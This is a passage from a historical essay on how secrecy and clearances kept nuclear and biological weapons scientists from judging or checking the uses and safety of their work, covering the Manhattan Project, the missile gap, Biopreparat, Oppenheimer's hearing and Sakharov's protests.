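Rotblat wondered why so many scientists who had joined because of Germany stayed after that reason was gone. The answer he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

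Secrecy partly explains why other scientists did not leave Los Alamos when Rotblat did. One reader of Belfield's essay commented that everyone there had the information on which Rotblat acted. But Rotblat said in his interview with Sherwin that Chadwick had access to high-level intelligence and that other people did not know what Chadwick had told him. The order to keep silent also meant that colleagues could not learn from Rotblat's example. But everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first bomb test, so the other reasons must have mattered more in those last months.

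The number who left also understates how many physicists objected. Marnham mentions in *Shadow of the Bomb* that a few leading physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, refused to have anything to do with the bomb. People with strong objections were therefore less likely to join Los Alamos.

Officials had their own reasons to continue. At the end of May 1945, three weeks after the German surrender, Szilard visited James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes said that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Byrnes also thought that a display of the weapon might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

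The officials responsible faced a political problem because Congress had voted the money with very little idea of what it was for. They could not justify the spending by pointing to an earlier public debate, but a bomb that helped to win the war would justify it.

An elected government is entitled to give a programme a new purpose, and in 1945 the United States was still fighting Japan. The scientists' original motive did not bind Truman. But no one any longer had to ask the founders whether the new purpose was acceptable, and Szilard organised a petition that summer partly to create an occasion when someone would have to.

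Belfield points out that in 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and James Conant, a chemist and wartime science administrator, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and they went on working for the government. Ellsberg believed that the only person to leave the programme because he objected to the bomb was his own father, who designed factories and kept his reason secret.

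*Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a 2024 forum post, recommends deciding before a project starts what would make you leave, and telling someone you trust. Rotblat had done something close to this. He had joined for a single reason, so he could tell when it no longer applied. For a scientist who joined to "help win the war", the reason would have applied until August 1945.

### The missile gap

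Rotblat had learned the truth about Germany from a well-connected friend. Ellsberg had clearances of his own, but for three years he believed secret intelligence that was wrong. He first worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, in the summer of 1958, when secret forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have a huge lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). As Ellsberg tells it, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61, with thousands to follow. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, and with them the means to retaliate. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous retirement plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

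In 1961 Ellsberg received a new intelligence estimate. By his account, it showed that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. He realized that the Soviets could have built many more in the years since their first test but had chosen not to, even though those were the only years in which such a force would have let them disarm the United States. That undermined the assumption behind most of RAND's work, which was that Moscow was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. Ellsberg later wrote that his clearances had been his undoing.

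Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues that secrecy sustained the error. The Army and the Navy had doubted the gap, but the government sidelined their views. The 1961 estimate was classified above Top Secret, so few people could learn that the gap was imaginary. He adds that fear of losing a clearance and the career that depends on it encourages people to conform. Ellsberg also described the glamour of belonging to a small group with secret knowledge.

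The argument seems right about the years before 1961, when outsiders could not examine the forecasts, but it is weaker for the years after. By Belfield's own dates, the new estimate circulated in June, and by October a senior official, Roswell Gilpatric, had signalled in a speech that the United States knew there was no gap.

Soviet secrecy probably did more to cause the original mistake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The correction came from American intelligence, so publishing the earlier forecasts would not by itself have revealed the true number, though it might have shown how little evidence supported them.

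Belfield concedes to a commenter that even accurate information did not slow the American build-up. By then, factories, budgets and war plans depended on the build-up. He also cites an earlier "bomber gap". From 1954 to 1957, American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had 30 of the M-4 bombers that had caused the alarm, and it produced only 93 in all.

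Ellsberg was an analyst, not a founder of missile technology, but founders inside a secret programme depend on the same kind of information. His clearance gave him the official forecasts but no independent way to test them, and he could not show them to a sceptical outsider.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake about the United States. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Belfield writes that Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. At least partly for that reason, the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

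Much of that programme worked behind a civilian front called Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s. Officially it developed medicines and vaccines, and it did produce some. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he credits Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with persuading the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Soviet genetics badly needed support after decades of political persecution, which gave a biologist an obvious reason to make that case. In this instance the scientist seems to have proposed the military purpose to the funder.

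Alibek believed for years that the Americans had a hidden programme of their own. He changed his mind after he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet inspection team in December 1991, nearly twenty years after the treaty. Few Biopreparat scientists ever had that chance, and the civilian cover made it harder for foreign colleagues to question their work.

In his replies to readers, Belfield writes that the Soviet programme had acquired a large political, military and industrial lobby with an interest in its growth. This lobby shaped how officials saw both the money already spent and the need for the weapons. By contrast, he says, Nixon ended the American programme before a comparable lobby could stop him.

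### How far the pattern holds

Szilard, Rotblat and their British colleagues all raised the possibility of an atomic bomb before any general asked for one, so the project was not a simple case of the military corrupting peaceful research. Its purpose later changed greatly, from deterring Germany to bombing Japan and impressing the Soviet Union, but the founders had already requested a bomb.

Some military research has also moved towards civilian use. In 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency began ARPANET, a computer network linking universities and other research centres. Its researchers could publish most of their work, and the civilian internet later used the network's methods. The US armed forces built the satellite navigation system GPS for their own use. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised to open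 the system to civilian aircraft, and in 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal.

Openness probably helped ARPANET more than its founders' intentions did. GPS became civilian because presidents decided it should, which shows that a funder can move a programme toward civilian use as well as toward weapons.

Rocketry also eventually returned to spaceflight, which had been von Braun's goal. After working on weapons for two governments, he and several of his associates launched the first American satellite and designed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward both intercontinental missiles and space launchers by as much as a decade.

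Governments sometimes cancel programmes even after spending a lot on them. As one commenter on Belfield's essay notes, President Kennedy cancelled a project to build nuclear-powered aircraft in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion.

Stefan Schubert, another commenter there, objected more generally that Belfield had based his lessons on two cases in which people overestimated an enemy, and had only briefly mentioned cases in which they underestimated one. In one of those, the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years after the war. Schubert wanted a survey of all the relevant cases before anyone drew a conclusion.

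Another reader suspected that criticism of the physicists relied on hindsight. In 1939 a German bomb was a serious possibility and would have been catastrophic, so the physicists might have been right to act even if the chance of one was small.

Belfield accepted much of this. He agreed that his cases could not show how often countries race against an imaginary rival, and that critics could accuse him of selecting cases by their outcome. He had meant them as a cautionary tale that a machine-learning researcher might remember at the right moment. He also agreed that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible given what people knew at the time. He still argued that accurate information would have been very valuable earlier, and that when it arrived, in 1944 and 1961, the programmes continued anyway.

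That reply is reasonable, but his larger historical claims are still open to doubt. He suggests that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. Both figures depend on guesses about what governments would have done without a feared rival, and two cases are too few to settle that question.

His cases also concern whether a threat was real, which is only part of how a programme's purpose changes. To find out how often military funding and secrecy turn peaceful work into weapons work, a researcher would need to list programmes whose founders had civilian or defensive aims, selecting them without knowing how they ended. The list would have to include programmes that stayed civilian, programmes that governments cancelled and programmes whose founders refused the money. It could also include current cases, such as AI companies that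 dropped their bans on military use.

The researcher would then record each programme's purpose from documents of the time, because founders' memories may change, as Rotblat's memory of Groves's remark did. The researcher would also need to compare these programmes with state-funded ones that remained open, to separate the effect of secrecy from that of military money. The sample might still miss secret programmes that ended quietly, because historians can't count those that are still secret.

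## How need-to-know rules and clearances exclude designers

Designers can object to a new use of their work only if they know about it and can reach somebody with the power to stop it. Governments have denied nuclear scientists both, by keeping some out of policy discussions from the start and revoking the clearances of others who had advised them for years.

### Frisch and Peierls

Early in 1940 two refugees, Otto Frisch from Austria and Rudolf Peierls from Germany, were working at the University of Birmingham. The university's secret radar research was closed to enemy aliens, so they had time to think about uranium. Peierls had worked out a formula for the critical size, the smallest lump of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls’s Interview*, recorded in 1979, he recalled hesitating to publish something so dangerous.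 Frisch then explained why a fast chain reaction in ordinary uranium was impractical, and Peierls decided he had no reason to withhold the formula.

Frisch asked what would happen with pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The question seemed fanciful because laboratories had separated isotopes only in minute quantities. The two men guessed the missing nuclear data, put it into the formula and got a critical mass of a few pounds instead of the tons they had expected.

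In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated that a "super-bomb" would release about as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy life over an area probably as large as the centre of a big city. They warned that radioactive material carried by the wind would kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but advised Britain to build one anyway to deter Germany. They had no information about a German bomb, but reasoned that German scientists could have had the same idea because all the relevant theory was in print (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*).

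Peierls typed the memorandum himself because he and Frisch did not want to trust a secretary, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. Mark Oliphant, their head of department, passed it to the government's scientists. The committee that would become MAUD met on 10 April 1940. It admitted only British-born scientists and at first told Frisch and Peierls nothing about its work.

Peierls was hardly an enemy alien by then. *1940–45*, a chapter on his war years, dates the approval of his naturalisation to February 1940, before the memorandum, but says that restrictions on his research continued to cause problems through the first year of the war. In GBH's *Interview with Rudolf Peierls, 1986*, he said it was ironic that officials had briefly ruled him ineligible to work on his own project.

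The exclusion lasted about five months. In September 1940 the committee set up a technical subcommittee that included Frisch and Peierls. The following March the committee split into a policy committee and a technical committee, and the two men sat only on the technical one. They had regained access to the research but had no formal say in what Britain did with it. Their foreign birth does not fully explain this, because the policy committee included Franz Simon, another refugee from Germany. That committee was small, with one representative from each university laboratory.

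### Bush's instruction and Groves's compartments

In the United States, President Roosevelt decided to separate the scientists from policy. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, briefed him on the British findings in October 1941. According to Ord, Bush also told him that British scientists were advising on how to use the weapon, which American scientists did not yet do. Roosevelt preferred the American arrangement and reserved policy for himself, the Vice President, the Secretary of War, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and James Conant.

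Bush then told the atomic scientists to help make the bomb and not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord cites Bush's diaries as evidence that Bush particularly wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, two prominent physicists on the project.

The instruction was reasonable in some ways, since Roosevelt answered to voters, Bush and Conant could explain the science to him, and every policy paper that circulated among physicists was another secret document that could leak. Ord still thinks excluding the scientists was a large mistake, because they did much of the best thinking on atomic policy while politicians gave it little attention. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from them, with no obligation to follow it, as it later did with RAND. That comparison is less encouraging than Ord suggests, because RAND's analysts believed in the missile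 gap for a long time, and asking for advice does little good when the advisers have the wrong information.

General Groves took over the project in September 1942 and added compartmentalisation. In his memoirs he argued that it improved efficiency as well as security, because it reminded scientists that they were there to make a weapon and not to satisfy their curiosity. He particularly distrusted Szilard. In October 1942 he drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign it.

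Peierls encountered the American secrecy rules in 1943, when he visited after a break in information exchange between Britain and the United States. Robert Oppenheimer, who by then directed Los Alamos, gave him explanations that seemed to contradict each other. When Peierls pointed this out, Oppenheimer replied, "You must remember that I'm not allowed to tell you everything I know." Someone from the National Academy of Sciences sat in on the conversation, and Peierls thought he was there as a witness in case anyone later accused Oppenheimer of saying too much.

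Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientific staff talk fairly freely inside Los Alamos. In return, the staff accepted isolation and limits on travel. Peierls, who moved there in June 1944, remembered a weekly meeting of all the scientists in the local cinema, where Oppenheimer reported the latest progress. A few military matters remained secret, such as the bomb's external shape and the aircraft that would carry it. Peierls said most of the scientists were not interested in those anyway.

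Groves had some reason to worry about this openness. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Peierls's group, was passing detailed documents on the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Tighter compartments might have limited what he could pass on, but they would also have made the design problems he was working on harder to solve.

Niels Bohr, perhaps the most eminent physicist after Einstein, got past Bush's rule. In 1944 he wrote a paper proposing that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. He got his ideas to Roosevelt. According to Ord, Roosevelt was convinced and sent him to Churchill. Churchill rejected the proposal outright.

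Ord probably overstates how far Bohr had convinced Roosevelt. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret note in which they rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he was not leaking information, especially to the Russians. Bohr had more access than almost any other scientist, but his advice made him a security suspect for a time.

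### The scientific panel and the Franck Report

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and postwar atomic policy. James Byrnes represented President Truman on it. Its members included Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton, but none of the bomb's designers. The committee could consult a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, who oversaw the project's laboratory in Chicago.

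The panel attended the committee's meeting on 31 May. The minutes record general agreement with Stimson's conclusion that the United States could not warn Japan. On 1 June, with the panel absent, the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

The scientists in Chicago had more time to think about such questions. The political scientist John Mark Hansen explains in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that the main work on the bomb had moved elsewhere by 1943. James Franck, a German physicist, was among those who remained. In the First World War, he had been an officer in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. Bohr had criticised him harshly for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply.

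Before joining the project, Franck got Arthur Compton to promise that, if the bomb neared completion, Franck could present his views on its use to someone at the top of the government. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard. The committee's report is dated 11 June.

Franck and his colleagues wrote that they claimed no special authority on politics, but that secrecy had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a danger unknown to everyone else. They expected the American lead to last only a few years. The United States would then need an international agreement to prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement depended on. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the government could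 consider using the bomb with the support of other countries and the American public.

Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June. They did not see Stimson and left it with his office. Compton had partly kept the promise, but he attached a letter criticising the report. He wrote that Franck's committee had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb might save, or the possibility that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

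The Interim Committee had also asked the scientific panel whether a non-lethal demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The panel replied on 16 June that its colleagues disagreed with one another, that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. The four men said they had no special competence in political and military problems.

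The panel's members had the expertise to doubt that a demonstration would work, since the bomb might fail in front of its audience and the United States would have very few to spare. But they lacked the facts about Japan needed to judge whether any other alternative was acceptable. Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." The panel did not know whether Japan might surrender for other reasons or whether an invasion was inevitable, but officials had told its members that it was.

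The government did not ask the panel whether to let Japan keep its emperor, though senior officials were discussing the question at the time. There is also no sign that it told the panel about Stalin's secret promise to enter the war against Japan. Both were relevant to how the war might end without the bomb. The panel could not have known about the most famous intercepted Japanese messages on peace talks, because Tokyo sent them in July.

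The panel's influence is hard to judge because it agreed with a recommendation the committee had already made. The committee reaffirmed its view on 21 June. A few days later Ralph Bard, the Navy's Under Secretary and a member of the committee, dissented and asked for Japan to receive a few days' warning. He had a clearance and no connection with the Chicago scientists, but he did not change the decision either. Better access alone would probably not have saved Franck's proposal.

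### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, to find out what its scientists thought. On 12 July Daniels polled 150 of them on how the United States should use any new weapons the project produced.

| Option in the Chicago poll, shortened | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use the weapons in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
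| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapons publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

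The most popular option is the most ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over a nearly empty area or an attack on a military target. Some of the 69 who chose it may have had in mind something close to Hiroshima, and others Franck's proposal. The results could mean that 83 percent of the scientists wanted some kind of demonstration before full use or instead of it, or that 61 percent accepted an early military use of some kind. The poll does show that few favoured using the bomb in whatever way was most effective, and that even fewer wanted to keep it hidden.

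### Szilard's petition

Szilard finished his petition to Truman on 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. He had softened an earlier version's opposition to using the bomb to attract more signatures. He and 69 others at Chicago signed the final text, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibility and the risk of an arms race. *Are you really in a race?* quotes their warning that if rival powers held such weapons without control, American cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

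At Los Alamos, where the scientists knew most about the bomb, the petition barely circulated. Szilard had sent a version to Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist and an old ally. Teller replied in early July that using the bomb might convince people of how terrible another war would be. He added that the scientists had worked on it by accident of history, which gave them no right to a say in how others used it. Years later he said Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition, arguing that scientists should not use their prestige to make political pronouncements. If Teller remembered correctly, Oppenheimer was discouraging others from giving the kind of advice he himself had given a few weeks earlier.

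Accounts differ on who stopped the petition. Ord writes, without giving a reference, that it never reached Truman because it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The surviving correspondence suggests a different route. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it on 24 July, with the poll results, to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy. Nichols passed it to Groves, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and Stimson's staff did not forward the petition because they regarded the matter as settled. Groves therefore seems responsible for much of the delay, and Stimson's office for the final decision not to send it on. Ord may have been thinking of Szilard's meeting with Byrnes in May.

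Faster delivery would probably have made little difference. On 25 July the Army ordered its air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The next day the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded Japan's surrender and threatened destruction. As Ord notes, it did not mention a new kind of weapon, so it was not the informed warning Szilard had wanted.

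Ord also says, again without a reference, that Groves fired many of the signatories. Other writers have repeated that many signatories lost their jobs in weapons work, but that is a weaker claim than that Groves dismissed them for signing. The Chicago laboratory was shrinking anyway, and many scientists wanted to return to universities when the war ended. At least one prominent signatory, Eugene Wigner, became research director of the government laboratory at Oak Ridge in 1946.

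The evidence of retaliation against Szilard himself is stronger. Groves had security agents follow him and in July 1945 was still looking for proof that he had broken the rules. When Szilard wanted to publish the petition after Hiroshima, the Army classified it as secret, although it contained no technical information about the bomb. The Army also warned him that releasing it could break the law and get him fired. Obama's order now bars officials from classifying something to prevent embarrassment, but in 1945 Szilard had no independent body to appeal to.

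### The 1949 report against the hydrogen bomb

After the war, Oppenheimer had a formal right to advise. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers for the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and he became its chairman. Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi also joined. These men had clearances, regular meetings and access to most of the Commission's information.

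In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Commission asked whether the United States should rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and has no obvious upper limit on its power. All eight members who attended the meeting recommended against a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

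Six members of the committee, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote in an annex that the hydrogen bomb could become an instrument of genocide and that the United States should never produce it. Fermi and Rabi called it evil in any light but wanted the government to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The committee favoured making more fission bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. It also urged the government to tell the public enough about the hydrogen bomb to explain its policy.

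The commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme, but Truman's military advisers and many members of Congress supported it. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, said he could not see how the United States would persuade a hostile Soviet Union to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes with Acheson and two other senior officials, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

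The scientists had given their advice, and the President had listened to other advisers and disagreed, so the scientists were not excluded from the decision. The public, however, had little part in it, because almost everyone who knew about the dispute was bound by secrecy. When Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* that spring, the Commission demanded cuts and had 3,000 printed copies burned. Bethe said the technical points were already public, but his clearance gave the government more power over what he could publish.

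The committee's influence declined further in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet" and stopped opposing development. In 1949 he had argued partly that the existing design might not work or might use too much scarce material, and he lost that argument when the new design solved the problem. The moral objection remained, but he had not made it separately from the technical one.

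### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 and stayed on as a consultant to the Commission. In December 1953 the Commission suspended his clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the Commission's general manager, sent him the charges. Most concerned his links with communists before and during the war, but one accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision.

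A three-member board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, so he could not see secret files that the Commission's lawyer could read. Security officers had already removed the classified papers from Oppenheimer's own safe at Princeton. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what it learned about his conversations with his lawyers. Teller testified that Oppenheimer was loyal but that he would feel safer if public matters rested in other hands.

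Two of the three board members found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed them. On 29 June the commissioners agreed by four votes to one. The majority dropped the charge about the hydrogen bomb and relied on his character and associations. The only dissenter was Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the atomic bomb project. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have ended his access by not renewing it.

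Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach to obtain information for the Soviet Union, which can be a reasonable ground for revoking a clearance. But the government had known about the lie for a decade, and the Commission had reviewed his file and cleared him in 1947. Between that review and the hearing, he had opposed the Air Force and much of the Commission on the most important weapons decision of the period. That opposition very likely influenced the timing of the hearing.

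In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities, annulled the 1954 decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and that the process had been unfair, but she did not retry the charges. The annulment could restore Oppenheimer's reputation, but it came too late to restore his access because he had died in 1967.

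### Sakharov and the Soviet tests

Andrei Sakharov began work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and played a central part in its design. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, in her introduction to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book, cites the historian Paul Josephson's view that the designers of the first Soviet bomb were loyal to their government and deeply sceptical of the West. Sakharov and other dissident scientists did not call for the abolition of nuclear weapons until the 1960s. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he had thought a balance of power necessary. He also believed that Stalin would have seen any American decision to stop work on the hydrogen bomb as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead. This belief counts against the hopes of Fermi and Rabi.

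Sakharov recalled that, at a banquet after the successful test of November 1955, he proposed a toast to the hope that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the test's military director, replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave others to direct their use. Sakharov had been in the programme for seven years and remembered the exchange as a shock.

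Sakharov's first protests were about fallout from nuclear tests. In a 1958 article he estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would cause about 10,000 deaths or serious illnesses over thousands of years, assuming that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. The Soviet government let him publish it while its own tests were paused and it was criticising American ones. When it prepared to resume testing that autumn, Sakharov persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, to raise the matter with Khrushchev, who refused to change the plan.

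In July 1961 Khrushchev told the senior weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing after another pause. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would mainly help the United States. At dinner Khrushchev answered in front of everyone that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped design the most powerful bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

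A year later Sakharov tried to stop one test. Two rival laboratories wanted to explode very similar devices, and he thought fallout from the second explosion would kill people for no useful purpose. He appealed to the minister in charge and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the test went ahead. His request was modest, since he accepted the weapon and objected only to testing it twice.

Sakharov had more success in 1962, when he suggested to the same minister that the Soviet Union accept a ban on all tests except those underground, which were hard to monitor. The minister passed the suggestion on, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in August 1963. Sakharov was proud of his part in it. President Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban in 1959, but Sakharov may have helped to revive the idea inside the Soviet government.

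In 1967 Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Communist Party leadership supporting an American proposal to limit missile defences, and asked to discuss it in the press. The leadership refused. The following year he circulated an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom without permission, and *The New York Times* published it in July 1968. Within weeks the government barred him from secret work without a hearing.

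### What the scientists could still influence

Scientists without access to policy discussions sometimes still influenced policy. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run the postwar atomic programme and set severe penalties for breaking secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who had taken part in the policy discussions, urged Congress to pass it. Szilard and many younger scientists, who had been outside those discussions, campaigned publicly against the bill and helped defeat it.

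The campaigners then supported the law that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Hansen counts this among their achievements, along with later campaigns for test bans and arms control and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that Chicago scientists founded to inform the public about nuclear dangers. He also says they wanted to free science from official secrecy. They largely failed in this, since the same law created the category of restricted data.

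Hansen believes that the scientists did well and that the rules they promoted helped prevent nuclear weapons from being used in war again. Ord is less impressed. He credits them with foresight and some notable successes, but describes them as "not obviously creating good effects overall". Their work created the bomb and, through espionage, helped the Soviet Union build one sooner.

Ord's verdict seems fair for the whole period from 1933, because it includes Szilard's success in getting the American programme started. It bears less on whether the government should have listened to the scientists in 1945. Ord thinks excluding them was a mistake, and their forecast of a short American monopoly proved right. Hansen's larger claim is hard to test because presidents and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to avoid nuclear war.

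Frisch and Peierls had their greatest influence before anyone classified their idea. Both later worked at Los Alamos, where Peierls led a group on implosion, the method of squeezing the bomb's core with explosives. He eventually became the senior British scientist there. He recalled that this position did not give him much to do.

Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton after 1954 and lectured widely on science and society. He no longer had the current information needed to challenge the government on weapons, and he seldom tried. Sakharov spoke out much more and suffered far more for it. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet government banished him to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed for nearly seven years.

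Mikhail Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. At a conference there the following February, more than eighteen years after losing his clearance, Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should no longer require limits on the American missile-defence programme before agreeing to cut nuclear missiles. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that requirement for medium-range missiles in Europe, and in December he and President Reagan signed a treaty eliminating them. Some of Gorbachev's own advisers had wanted the same change, so Sakharov's share of the credit is uncertain.

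## How safety is judged when outsiders cannot check

Franck, Oppenheimer and Sakharov argued with officials about whether to build, use or test a weapon. Governments were more willing to defer to the designers on whether a device would behave as predicted. But because of secrecy, the people who had built the device were usually the only ones who could check the calculations.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

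In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer led a small group of physicists studying an early idea for the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller noticed that any nuclear explosion would create heat without precedent on Earth. He wondered whether it could start a fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water that would spread around the planet. Ord points out that a single test could have caused this disaster, whether it was an American test or a secret German one.

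Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to inform Arthur Compton, his superior. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were unjustified. Bethe reckoned that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Teller agreed after further calculations.

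In 1946, after the United States had exploded five nuclear bombs, Teller and two colleagues wrote a secret Los Alamos report setting out the argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They saw no way for the reaction to spread, but wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and deserved more work.

It is unclear whether anyone put a number on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a figure and said ignition was impossible.

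Nobody outside the project could check the calculation, because a reviewer would have had to learn that the United States was designing an atomic bomb. Ord remarks that a typical academic paper gets more external review than this did. The physicists also wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch, which both could have done in secret.

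Ord also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough. A wartime government could reply that it had no safe way to consult anyone else.

German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer recalled asking Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German programme, whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer. The two sides could not compare their reasoning.

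### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Bethe was right, as far as anyone can tell. But a correct conclusion does not show that the checking was good enough, and Compton had to decide before he knew how things would turn out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this situation. A report that puts a risk at one in a million really gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own analysis is sound. The overall probability also depends on what might happen if the analysis is flawed:

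P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound analysis) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed analysis) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the stated risk is one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and the risk of disaster is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, the total is about 51 in a million. Almost all of that 51 comes from the second term, so halving the stated risk through a more refined calculation would lower the total by less than 1 percent.

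A second analysis can help much more. The table uses the same illustrative risks and assumes that the one-in-a-million figure holds if at least one analysis is sound.

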